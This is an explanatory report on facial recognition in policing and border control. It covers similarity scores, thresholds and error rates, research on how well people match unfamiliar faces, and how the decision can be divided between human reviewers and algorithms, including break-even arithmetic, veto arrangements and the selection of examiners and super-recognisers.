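# Forensic face matching and human oversight of facial recognition in policing and border control

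## Where people take part in facial recognition

Facial recognition is software that estimates how alike two faces are. Police forces use it to suggest who an unknown person might be, and border agencies use it to check that a traveller is the rightful holder of a passport. In forensic face matching, a person makes the same comparison by eye, looking at two images, or at an image and someone standing in front of them, and deciding whether they show the same person. The two are now usually combined, so that the software produces a score or a list of similar faces and a person looks at the result before anyone makes an arrest or turns a traveller back.

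The value of a human check depends partly on what the software has already determined and partly on how well people compare strangers' faces, which most people do worse than they expect.

### From two faces to a score

The software finds the face in an image, converts it into a list of numbers called a vector or template, and compares that list with the list for another face. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, explain that current systems do the conversion with deep convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of small pattern detectors. Early layers respond to lines and dots, later layers combine these into corners and curves, and the last layers produce the vector. The network learns these detectors from training photographs instead of having them written by a programmer. It needs several varied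 photographs of each person to learn how the same face can look different as light and angle change. One training set, MegaFace, holds 4.7 million images of 672,000 people.

The angle or distance between two vectors gives the similarity score. A high score means the images probably show the same person, but someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. To do this, a tester can take pairs of images already known to show the same person or different people, decide what share of the different-person pairs the system may wrongly report as matches, and find the score that produces that share.

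A threshold is a point on one product's scale, not a probability. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that some British live systems use a threshold of 0.6. This does not mean a 60% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Only tests of that product can show how often it errs at that threshold.

A facial recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports two different people as the same person, and a false negative fails to match two images of one person. Changing the match threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In an example system that Noyes and Hill use, a threshold that accepts 10% of different-person pairs rejects 13% of same-person pairs. Tightening it to accept only 1% of different-person pairs raises wrongful rejections to 30%, and at 0.1% they reach 53%. A better algorithm lowers both error rates.

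The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. A passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison, checking a face against a single claimed identity. A police database search is one-to-many, comparing one face with every face on file. A rate of one false match per 1,000 pairs of different people would be tolerable at a gate. If that rate held for every comparison, a search of 10,000 photographs would produce about ten false matches, and a search of the 16.5 million facial records in Britain's Police National Database would produce about 16,500.

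Police searches often avoid this flood by dropping the threshold and asking for a fixed number of the most similar faces, called the candidate list. NIST (2019), the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". A search with a threshold can return no faces, but a candidate list is always full, even when the right person isn't in the database, so the reviewer has to be ready to reject every face on it. NIST also found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to adjudicate. Algorithms have improved since 2019, but the hard cases NIST described involved ageing, injury and poor image quality, which also make the comparison harder for a person.

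Published error rates depend on what the errors are divided by. POST reports that the live facial recognition system of London's Metropolitan Police raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts were 0.0003% of the faces scanned and about 0.5% of the alerts. The 0.5% is the relevant figure for an officer looking at an alert. Neither percentage covers people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, and nobody can count them in ordinary use. Even counting the true matches requires someone to establish who each person was, and Noyes and Hill point out that the few reports on police trials often took the operator's own verdict as the truth.

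### Four uses, and who decides what

British police use the term "retrospective facial recognition" for a search made after an event. An investigator has an image from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera and wants to identify the person in it. Under the Metropolitan Police's policy for such searches, *Retrospective Facial Recognition*, a trained user confirms which face in the image to search. The user then receives potential matches in ranked order with their scores, and judges whether any is viable and worth sending to the investigating officer. The policy allows searches for suspects, missing people, victims and people with important information. Forces in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, according to POST.

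In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A score above the threshold triggers an alert. Officers then compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. They usually work close to the camera, but this is changing. Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police plan to have fixed cameras across London's West End by the end of 2026, with some officers monitoring them remotely and others on the street.

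Police officers use mobile facial recognition when a person in front of them cannot or will not give a name, according to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide for the public. The officer takes a photograph, and an app searches it against a list of known people. South Wales and Gwent Police use such an app, and the Metropolitan Police began a six-month pilot with 100 officers in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London police transparency push raises more facial recognition concerns*. The same officer can take the photograph, read the result and act on it within a minute or two, leaving little opportunity for anyone else to check the result.

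Unlike the other systems, the passport gate makes a one-to-one comparison and lets most people through without anyone looking at them. The gate checks that the passport's chip is genuine, photographs the traveller and compares the photograph with the image on the chip. It may also search a watchlist. If a check fails or times out, the traveller goes to an officer. Noyes and Hill cite 2015 guidelines from Frontex, the EU border agency, that limit false positives to 0.1% and false negatives to 5%, and require a human operator to monitor every automated system.

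The table sets out the points at which a person decides.

| Decision | Retrospective search | Live facial recognition | Mobile check | Passport gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the image or watchlist | Trained user confirms the face and selects an approved image library | Police compile a watchlist for the operation | Officer photographs the person | Nobody at the gate: one image is on the chip, a camera takes the other |
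| Setting the threshold | Police set the length of the candidate list, or a minimum score | Force sets it, with a target for false alerts | Force configures the app in advance | Border agency sets it, within limits for both errors |
| Reviewing the match | Trained user, then the investigating officer | Trained officers or staff | Usually the officer who took the photograph | Border officer, for referred travellers only |
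| Acting on it | Investigating officer | Officer on the street | Same officer | The gate opens by itself; an officer decides referred cases |
| Supervising the whole | Senior officer responsible for the system | Authorising officer for the deployment, chief officer for the force | Senior officers in charge of the app | Operator watching the gates, and the agency's managers |

Humans can review the results of facial recognition in both policing and border control, but they catch opposite kinds of error. Police reviewers look at matches that the software has suggested, so they can catch false positives, but they never see a suspect whom the algorithm left off the list. At a passport gate, the officer sees travellers whom the gate did not accept. Many of them are the true owners of their passports, and the officer can correct these false negatives, but an impostor whose face the gate accepts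 walks through unexamined.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Almost everyone can recognise a friend in a bad photograph, which leads people to misjudge how well they would recognise a stranger. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, showed this difference with a sorting task. They downloaded 20 photographs each of two Dutch celebrities, printed them in greyscale, shuffled them, and asked 20 British students who did not know either woman to sort them into one pile per person. The students had no limit on time or the number of piles.

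The students' median answer was 7.5 people, and their answers ranged from 3 to 16, so none gave the correct answer of two. When 20 Dutch volunteers who knew the celebrities sorted the same cards, almost all separated the two women without error. The photographs therefore held enough information for people who knew the women to identify them.

Jenkins and colleagues' explanation is that a face looks very different from one photograph to the next, depending on expression, age, lighting and camera, and that people who don't know the face cannot tell these differences from differences between people. Being familiar with a face means having learned how that particular face varies. This knowledge does not carry over to other faces, and it can be patchy even for one person. For example, a colleague may know someone's adult face but fail to recognise them as a child in a school photograph. An officer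 who has looked at thousands of strangers is therefore still unfamiliar with the next stranger's face.

In *Evaluating face identification expertise*, the record of an expert workshop, White, Towler and colleagues (2020) describe the result as viewers seeing seven people where there were two. They note that officials almost always compare unfamiliar faces at work, and that passport officers have done no better than students on a standard matching test. They also distinguish matching, where both faces are in view, from recognising a face seen earlier, as an eyewitness does at a line-up. Reviewing an algorithm's suggestion is a matching task, so the reviewer does not have to rely on memory, which fails even more often than matching when faces are unfamiliar.

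The card experiment is a limited guide to police work. Nearly all the errors split one woman into several; on average, each student put the two women in the same pile less than once. A reviewer with a candidate list faces the opposite risk, of treating two people as one, because the algorithm has filled the list with the faces most similar to the one in question. In a later experiment, *Telling faces together*, viewers sorted the cards very accurately when researchers told them how many people the cards showed. Police reviewers can't get an equivalent hint, because nobody can tell them whether the wanted person is on the list.

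### Measuring skill and caution separately

A reviewer who answers "different" to every pair will never cause a false positive, but will miss every true match. Psychologists therefore report both sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Response bias, written c, measures which answer they lean towards when unsure. Psychologists calculate both from H, the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer correctly calls "same", and F, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer wrongly calls "same".

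d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means guessing. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to say "same". (If a study counts the detection of an impostor as the correct "hit", the sign of c flips, so it is worth checking.)

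In a hypothetical test, two reviewers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs. Reviewer A says "same" to 84 of the same-person pairs and 16 of the different-person pairs, which gives d′ = 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 with these rounded values, and c = 0. Reviewer B says "same" to 69 and 7, which gives d′ = 0.50 + 1.48 = 1.98 and c = 0.49. A is right on 168 pairs and B on 162, so B has a slightly lower percentage correct, although the two are practically equal in their skill at telling the pairs apart. B needs to see more likeness before saying "same", and so makes fewer than half as many false positives as A but nearly twice as many false negatives.

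The choice between A and B depends on the consequences of a mistake, as does the choice of an algorithm's threshold. The distinction also matters when judging whether a training course or a new screen layout has improved reviewers. If false positives fell but d′ did not change, the reviewers became more cautious about declaring a match but no better at comparing faces.

### Approving a match and overseeing a system

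Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that judging one match at a time is a different job from oversight, although people often use one word for both. A process that needs someone to approve its outputs cannot continue without that person. In a retrospective search, for example, no name reaches the investigating officer until a trained user has judged the match viable. An overseer, such as the operator watching a row of passport gates, monitors a process that would run without them and can correct or stop it.

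Baum and Laux add that a person counts as an overseer only if they are properly prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Someone who has to click "approve" on every match, but does so without really judging it, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it.

The two jobs also need different information. A reviewer approving a match compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. An overseer has to judge whether false alerts are becoming more common, whether they fall more heavily on one group, and whether the threshold or the watchlist should change. An officer who sees one alert at a time cannot work that out from the alerts. One person may hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that running a process reduces the distance needed to criticise it, and they suggest adding another overseer at a higher level. Under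 the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, trained personnel review the alerts, an officer of at least superintendent rank normally authorises the deployment in writing, and a chief officer is accountable for the force's overall use of the technology. The College asks forces to keep this strategic governance separate from operational decision-makers where possible.

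The White workshop gives four reasons for involving a person in facial recognition: accuracy, accountability, ethical use and legal protection against the errors of automated systems. The legal reason is concrete for the police, because software cannot exercise an officer's power to stop or arrest someone. Accuracy, accountability and lawful authority each require something different of the person involved. Accuracy requires someone who can catch the algorithm's mistakes, which can be tested. Accountability requires a named person whose reasons are recorded, though that person may still be wrong. Lawful authority comes with an office or rank, but a rank such as superintendent is not evidence of skill at comparing faces.

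## Dividing the decision between person and algorithm

An agency that uses facial recognition must decide who judges the faces and in what order. A person can see the algorithm's answer and then decide. The person and the algorithm can judge separately, with a fixed rule to combine their judgements. The algorithm can decide by itself and refer only the cases it can't settle to a person. Or a person can decide without any algorithm. The choice affects accuracy, because adding a person to a good algorithm can make the result worse.

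### Four arrangements

In most police uses, the reviewer sees the algorithm's suggested match and then accepts or rejects it. This suits database searches because they produce a list of candidates rather than an identification. The reviewer may also know things that the software doesn't compare, for example that the man in the footage is much shorter than the man on the list. The drawback is that the reviewer no longer judges the faces independently. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, their 2021 evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry, White, Towler and colleagues warn that a displayed match score can bias the person reading it.

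A reviewer who judges the faces before seeing the algorithm's answer avoids being biased by it. The reviewer rates how alike the faces are, the algorithm produces its own score, and a formula such as an average combines the two. This helps most when the person and the algorithm make different mistakes. In 2021, when White and colleagues called it a potential route to better forensic comparison, it was still a proposal. It is also hard to use in a database search, because nobody can rate millions of faces before the software narrows them down. A reviewer who rates the shortlist without seeing the scores still knows that the algorithm scored every face on it as similar.

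Passport gates let the algorithm decide and send only the travellers it cannot match to an officer, which saves staff time. The two images are usually good, and the traveller wants to be recognised. But if the algorithm wrongly matches a traveller to a passport, no officer reviews the decision.

Courts have relied on experts who compare faces by eye. White and colleagues knew of no case in which a party had submitted an algorithm's one-to-one comparison as evidence. Unlike a similarity score, an expert can give reasons and answer questions about them. But people working alone also make serious mistakes. The Conversation's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* describes the case of Steve Talley, whom US police arrested after a series of bank robberies in 2014. His estranged ex-wife identified him in CCTV footage, and an FBI facial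 examiner supported her identification. Talley spent almost two months in maximum-security detention for robberies he had not committed.

### Combining independent judgements

The main evidence for combining judgements comes from Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), who tested five groups of people and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Twelve pairs showed the same person twice and eight showed two different people. The researchers picked pairs that students and older algorithms had failed on in earlier studies, though all the photographs were roughly frontal and taken with a decent camera.

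Three of the groups were face specialists. Facial examiners make slow, methodical comparisons that may go to court. Facial reviewers, as the study calls them, make quicker comparisons, often to produce leads for investigators. The super-recognisers had natural ability but no formal training. Fingerprint examiners, whose forensic training is not in faces, served as a comparison group, and students represented the general public. The students did the test in one sitting, while everyone else had three months and could use image software.

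Each person rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people). The researchers used the ratings to calculate the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

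| Group | People tested | Median AUC, one person | Median AUC, several people averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.0 with four |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

The differences between the three specialist groups were not statistically significant, but individual scores varied widely. Every specialist group included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included at least one person with a perfect score. Examiners seldom made highly confident errors. They gave the strongest same-person rating (+3) to 0.9% of different-person pairs and the strongest different-person rating (−3) to 1.8% of same-person pairs.

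The four algorithms dated from 2015 to 2017, and their scores covered almost the same range as the people's. The oldest scored 0.68, level with the students. The next scored 0.76, level with the fingerprint examiners. The two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, and the better one scored higher than 73% of the specialists.

Phillips and colleagues combined a person with an algorithm by rescaling the algorithm's scores to run from −3 to +3 and taking a plain average of the two ratings. If an examiner leans towards "same" and gives +1 to a pair that shows two different people, but the algorithm gives −3, the average is −1, which puts the pair below most of the true matches. One examiner averaged with the best algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than two examiners averaged together. The researchers infer that people and algorithms have different weaknesses and can partly offset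 each other's. Averaging an examiner with the 2016 algorithm was about as good as adding a second examiner, but the 2015 algorithm added nothing.

A median of 1.0 on 20 pairs means that, for at least half of the examiners, averaging their ratings with the algorithm's put all 12 same-person pairs above all eight different-person pairs. This doesn't prove that casework would be free of errors, because a police force would still have to choose the combined score at which it declares a match, and it would often be working from much worse images. Phillips and colleagues asked for tests with low-quality images, video, other viewpoints and more diverse faces. Their participants also judged without seeing the algorithm's score, so the gain may not hold for a reviewer who has already seen it.

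### How far algorithms have moved since 2018

The algorithm scores in that study are now out of date. In NIST's one-to-one tests of September 2026, four algorithms tied for first place on mugshots, each failing to match 0.20% of same-person pairs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that the threshold used for that figure accepts one different-person pair in 100,000.

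The accuracy of a database search depends heavily on the image. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST FRTE* reports that a leading algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 0.05% of the people it should have found when it searched 1.6 million mugshots for a match to another mugshot. The miss rate was 0.55% when the search image came from a webcam, 4.74% when the system compared visa photographs with images from a self-service kiosk, and 7.50% when it compared faces in profile with mugshots.

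These rates can't be compared directly with the AUC scores, because NIST counts misses at a fixed threshold on large collections of ordinary images, whereas Phillips and colleagues measured how well each judge ranked a few very hard pairs. NIST's images are also easier to match than much police material. White and colleagues note that people in such tests look straight at the camera in good light, and that the databases are often smaller than those the police search. The real error rate for a dark, tilted CCTV frame is mostly unknown.

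A simple average of an examiner's and an algorithm's judgements works well when the two are about equally accurate, as an examiner and the best algorithm were in 2018. Algorithms have since improved, and giving an ordinary reviewer half the weight alongside a much stronger algorithm may reduce accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites evidence that adding a weaker human judgement can lower accuracy below the algorithm's own. A formula could weight each judge by past accuracy with similar images, but somebody would have to measure that accuracy first.

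### When the person sees the answer first

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested the more usual arrangement, in which the person knows the algorithm's answer before deciding. They ran five online experiments with members of the British public. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces without help, half of which showed the same person. They then judged another 84 pairs with a line on the screen that began "Computer says" and ended with "same" or "different". A control group saw "offline" instead. The researchers told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong, and in most of the experiments also told them exactly how accurate it was.

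The computer was a simulation based on a real algorithm from the University of Surrey. The real algorithm got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers had to add errors to the simulation. In the first four experiments, they reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. In the last experiment, they chose the errors based on how hard people found the pairs.

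| What participants saw | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Answer and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Good algorithm, accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Good algorithm, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor algorithm, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
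| Errors on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

People always did better with a good algorithm than without one, but never as well as the algorithm alone. In the first experiment, the algorithm alone made two errors in 84 pairs, while people using it made about 14. They overruled many of its correct answers even though they knew it was right 97.6% of the time. They also accepted some of its wrong answers. When the algorithm wrongly judged two people to be the same, accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than when people worked unaided. Neither showing the similarity score nor stating the algorithm's accuracy made a significant difference. The poor algorithm did no measurable harm, so participants were not simply copying its answers.

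The experiment with easy errors is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a reviewer to catch obvious mistakes. Carragher and Hancock placed the algorithm's errors on face pairs that about 90% or more of people had judged correctly without its help. They expected participants to correct these errors, follow the algorithm on the other pairs, and so outperform it. Instead, participants scored 82.9% against the algorithm's 90.5%, and its wrong labels made them less accurate even on the easy pairs.

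The participants were lay people paid £2.50, and trained staff might do better. But job title alone is no reason to expect this, since individual passport officers in an earlier study scored anywhere from 57% to 95%. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the conditions at a passport gate, where far fewer than half of travellers are impostors.

### When review reduces total error

Three numbers determine whether a reviewer makes an algorithm's results better or worse. Let e be the share of pairs that the algorithm gets wrong, f the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the errors that remain are those the reviewer failed to correct plus those the reviewer created:

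error rate after review = (1 − f) × e + s × (1 − e)

Review helps only if this is smaller than e. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

s < f × e / (1 − e)

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 pairs, the algorithm makes 25 errors. A reviewer who corrects 60% of them fixes 15 and leaves 10. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 5% of the 975 correct answers, that adds about 49 errors, and the total rises from 25 to about 59. To avoid increasing the total, the reviewer could wrongly overturn no more than 15 of the 975, or about 1.5%.

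In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the algorithm gave 82 correct answers and made only two errors. Participants made about 14 errors, so at least 12 of those errors must have been correct answers that they overturned. They therefore overturned at least 14% of the algorithm's correct answers, far more than the 2.4% that even someone who fixed both of its errors could overturn without doing worse than the algorithm alone.

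As algorithms improve, reviewers can overturn fewer correct answers before review reduces overall accuracy. If the algorithm errs on 0.2% of pairs and the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors, the limit is about one correct answer in 830. Reviewing every result becomes harder to justify on accuracy grounds unless reviewers improve as fast as the software.

Having people review only the doubtful cases can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose that 20 of the 25 errors lie among the 100 pairs closest to the threshold, and the reviewer sees only those. If the reviewer again corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 5% of the correct answers, eight errors remain and four are created. Adding the five errors that nobody reviewed gives 17, down from 25. The gain would disappear if the reviewer spoiled 15% or more of the correct answers among the doubtful pairs. The argument for referral also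 assumes that people do as well on the doubtful pairs as on the rest, but Carragher and Hancock found that people and the algorithm tended to struggle with the same pairs. The link was fairly strong for same-person pairs (a correlation of 0.56) and weaker for different-person pairs (0.27, ignoring the sign), so people may have more to add when judging whether two lookalikes are the same person.

Human review is much easier to justify when the system returns a candidate list with no similarity threshold. Removing the reviewer would mean treating the top-ranked face as the match, which is wrong whenever the wanted person isn't in the database. If the person were missing in 40% of searches, the algorithm's error rate would be at least 40%. At a 40% error rate, a reviewer who corrected 60% of the errors could overturn up to 40% of the correct matches without doing net harm.

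### The case for a veto

The break-even formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in police work some are worse than others. A false positive can send an innocent person to jail. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail in the United States after a false match. A false negative usually leaves investigators where they were before the search, but that is serious if the person they missed is a kidnapped child or a violent offender.

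One response is to let the reviewer reject a match but never create one. Suppose, again hypothetically, that half of the 1,000 pairs show the same person, and that the algorithm's 25 errors are 10 false positives and 15 false negatives. The reviewer sees only the 495 pairs that the algorithm labels as matches. Catching 60% of the false positives removes six, but wrongly rejecting 5% of the 485 true matches adds about 24 false negatives. Total errors rise from 25 to 43, while false positives fall from 10 to 4. The veto is worthwhile if a false positive does more than about four times as much harm as a false negative, and a police force could reasonably decide that a wrongful arrest does.

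Testimony on openparliament.ca (2022) supports a limited role of this kind. Rob Jenkins, the psychologist who led the card-sorting experiment, told Canadian parliamentarians that human oversight lets people catch egregious errors before anyone acts on them. He added that we should expect people to introduce their own errors if they make the final decision.

Letting a human reviewer veto the algorithm's matches works only if investigators don't treat the reviewer's approval as extra evidence. White and colleagues warn that an early mistake can bias how investigators interpret all later evidence. An investigator who hears that a colleague has "confirmed" a match may look less hard for evidence against it, so a reviewer who approves a false positive can leave the suspect worse off than if nobody had reviewed the match.

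Officers at a passport gate can do the opposite and turn a non-match into a match, and their typical mistake is to admit an impostor whom the algorithm had stopped. If an agency wants officers to be able to reject travellers whom the gate has matched, it has to show them some of those travellers.

### Necessary but not sufficient

White and colleagues argue that facial recognition in forensic work needs human intervention, interpretation and monitoring. One reason is that database software supplies only candidates, so a person has to make the identification. They also consider the algorithms too inaccurate on investigators' images for anyone to trust a match unchecked. They cite the UK's Surveillance Camera Code, under which use of the technology "should always involve human intervention" before a decision that harms someone.

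The Federation of American Scientists disputes a commentator's claim that it is "stunningly easy" to control biased algorithms by requiring additional confirmation of each match. Algorithms, it says, tend to fail on difficult faces, where people fail too. People are also less accurate with faces of other races, so a human check may repeat the algorithm's uneven error rates instead of correcting them. Under New York's police rules, searches go through a specialist unit that reviews the matches, and a match counts only as a lead. Officers still arrested Trevis Williams after a false match, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the victim's first description of the suspect.

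Like the Federation, White and colleagues say that human intervention is not sufficient. They report that staff who used this software every day made errors in half of their decisions on lists of just eight faces. The researchers put more trust in choosing skilled reviewers, while the Federation puts more in strict rules about when police may search and what they may do with the result.

The case that human review is necessary is strongest for database searches, where the software does not settle who the person is and the images are often poor. It is weaker for a one-to-one comparison of two good photographs, where current algorithms err so rarely that an ordinary reviewer who checks every answer will probably add more mistakes than they remove. People are still needed there to handle referrals, to veto decisions where one kind of error is much worse than the other, and to take responsibility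 for the outcome. A particular force cannot infer from this how good its own reviewers are. White and colleagues recommend that each organisation test its people and software together, on images like those in its own cases. These tests would also give the organisation its own values of f and s.

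## Choosing, testing and training the people who compare faces

Whether human review reduces errors depends on who does it, so an agency has to decide whom to hire, how to test them and what to teach them. Many agencies give staff a short course and expect them to learn the rest through practice, but tests of working staff give little support for this.

### What passport officers' experience is worth

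In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office during normal working hours. The officers had spent an average of eight years and seven months in the job, and all but three had taken a short course in comparing photographs. For the live test, 34 students played passport applicants at the desks of 30 officers. Each student handed over a card with a code number. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph for ten seconds, either of the student or of the most similar-looking person from a small pool of students of the same sex. The students did not know which photograph the officer was seeing, so their behaviour could not give away the answer.

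The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The conditions were easy, because the genuine photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had just 17 people from whom to choose a lookalike. Someone using another person's passport may resemble its owner much more closely.

Two years later, the researchers tested 27 officers and 38 students on pairs of photographs. Each pair showed a new photograph of one of the earlier applicants beside either one taken two years earlier or an official ID photograph. Across both groups, participants were right on 71% of same-person pairs and 89% of different-person pairs. The officers took much longer than the students but did better in only one of the four conditions, the same-person pairs that included an official ID photograph.

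These percentages give a rough d′ of 2.6 for the live test and 1.8 for the photographs. The response bias changed direction, from c = −0.2 (a slight lean towards "same") to c = 0.35 (a lean towards "different"). The photograph figures include the students, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agency shouldn't assume a reviewer will be equally cautious with every kind of image.

Length of service did not predict accuracy in either test or on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs on which officers averaged 79% and the general population 81%. Each test had about 30 officers, so the researchers could have missed a weak benefit of experience, and they did not follow anyone through a career. Still, the results give an agency no reason to treat long service as evidence of skill. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from practice because they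 rarely find out whether they were right. Daily work with facial recognition software doesn't seem to help either. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, officers who checked about 60 candidate lists a day did no better than untrained students.

The differences between individual officers were much larger than any effect of experience. Some scored 100%, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

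### How examiners and super-recognisers work

Facial examiners and super-recognisers both match faces more accurately than the public. Examiners compare one feature at a time, while super-recognisers decide quickly and seem to take in the face as a whole.

In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave seven super-recognisers a face-matching test that examiners and students had taken in an earlier study. When people saw each pair of faces for two seconds, examiners did no better than students, and super-recognisers did far better than both groups. Examiners outperformed students only when they had up to 30 seconds.

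Super-recognisers may also compare individual features when they have time. In *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023), Dunn, Towler and colleagues showed people pairs of upside-down faces, which are hard to see as a whole. When people had two seconds per pair, turning the faces upside down lowered super-recognisers' accuracy as much as students' and more than examiners'. It lowered super-recognisers' accuracy no more than examiners' when they had 30 seconds.

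Towler and colleagues then compared 16 examiners with 37 super-recognisers on the 2018 proficiency test of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, which forensic staff take to show that their work is good enough. The test has 20 difficult pairs of face images, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Participants rated each pair from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to +5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive".

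| Result | Facial examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (AUC) | 91.0% | 88.0% |
| Average time for the whole test | 8.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| "Inconclusive" answers | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Response bias (c) | −0.10 | −1.08 |
| Share of errors that were confident "same person" answers (+4 or +5) | 0% | 31.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Both groups beat the 106 novices, who averaged 76.2%. Of these novices, 65 were Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Teams of two to seven people from 19 forensic laboratories submitted joint answers and did best, averaging 97.4%.

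Examiners and super-recognisers differed mainly in how they used the scale. Examiners tended to give cautious ratings when they were wrong, and often answered "inconclusive" on pairs that misled super-recognisers. Super-recognisers leaned strongly towards "same" and were sometimes very confident when they were wrong. The AUC figures don't show this difference because they measure only how well a person ranks the pairs.

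The examiners made no confident false positives, but they judged only 112 different-person pairings (16 examiners judging seven pairs each). If those judgements were independent, a true rate of up to about 3% for this error could still have produced none. Examiners in the 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues did occasionally make it.

Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognisers for work where speed matters and missing a face could have serious consequences, such as surveillance, border control and reviewing database searches. They recommend examiners for court evidence and asylum decisions, where an error may be permanent. Their advice on database searches is open to question, because a candidate list consists of people who look like the suspect, and a reviewer who leans towards judging faces to be the "same" person is more likely to pick one of them wrongly. The researchers answer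 that further investigation can often rule out a false positive quickly, but this is true only if investigators look for independent evidence before they act. Police work alone doesn't seem to make super-recognisers more cautious, since those from a police unit leaned further towards "same" than those from the general public.

### Proven performance or a qualification

The 2020 workshop that White and colleagues convened at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) defined expertise as "the consistent demonstration of superior performance on task(s) representative of the claimed expertise". "Consistent" means one good result isn't enough, because it may be luck. "Superior" usually means more accurate than an average person, though an agency deciding whether to automate a task might compare people with an algorithm instead. "Representative" means the test must resemble the job. A person who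 matches passport photographs well has not shown that they can match a CCTV still to a mugshot, or a child to a photograph taken years earlier.

The definition leaves out training, seniority and colleagues' recommendations. The workshop based this on results like those from Sydney. Across 29 comparisons of professionals with novices, most groups who compared faces quickly in their daily work did no better than the public. The workshop also warned against relying on the proficiency tests that many forensic organisations use. Most of these tests are easier than real cases, and in many of them an answer counts as right if it matches the majority's answer, which may be wrong.

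Noyes and Moreton, who both took part in the workshop, argued for a formal profession in evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2021. The UK then had no national training or qualification requirements for people who operated facial recognition or reviewed its results. At a workshop they ran for British police officers in 2020, they found that many officers with access to the technology had a limited understanding of it. They called for formal roles, continuing training and regular tests on realistic images with known answers.

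People who compare faces also need to know what a similarity score means, when an image is too poor to use and how to record their reasons. Matching tests don't measure this knowledge, so an agency has to teach it, and a qualification can certify that a person has learned it. But the certificate is evidence that its holder can match faces only if the course ended with a valid test of that skill. Noyes and Moreton's proposal includes such tests, so it is compatible with the workshop's definition. An agency could require both a proven ability to compare faces and a qualification in using the system.

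For police work, the definition of expertise should cover types of error and confidence as well as accuracy. The super-recognisers in the proficiency test were as accurate as the examiners, but almost a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident false positives, in which they judged two different people to be the same person. An agency should set a separate limit on false positives and check whether candidates are less confident when they are wrong.

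### What a matching test measures

*GFMT2* (White, Guilbert and colleagues, 2022) describes a new version of the Glasgow test. Average scores on the original had risen from about 82% to just under 90%, perhaps because many of its face pairs had appeared in published papers. A test can't distinguish good performers from excellent ones if most people score near the top.

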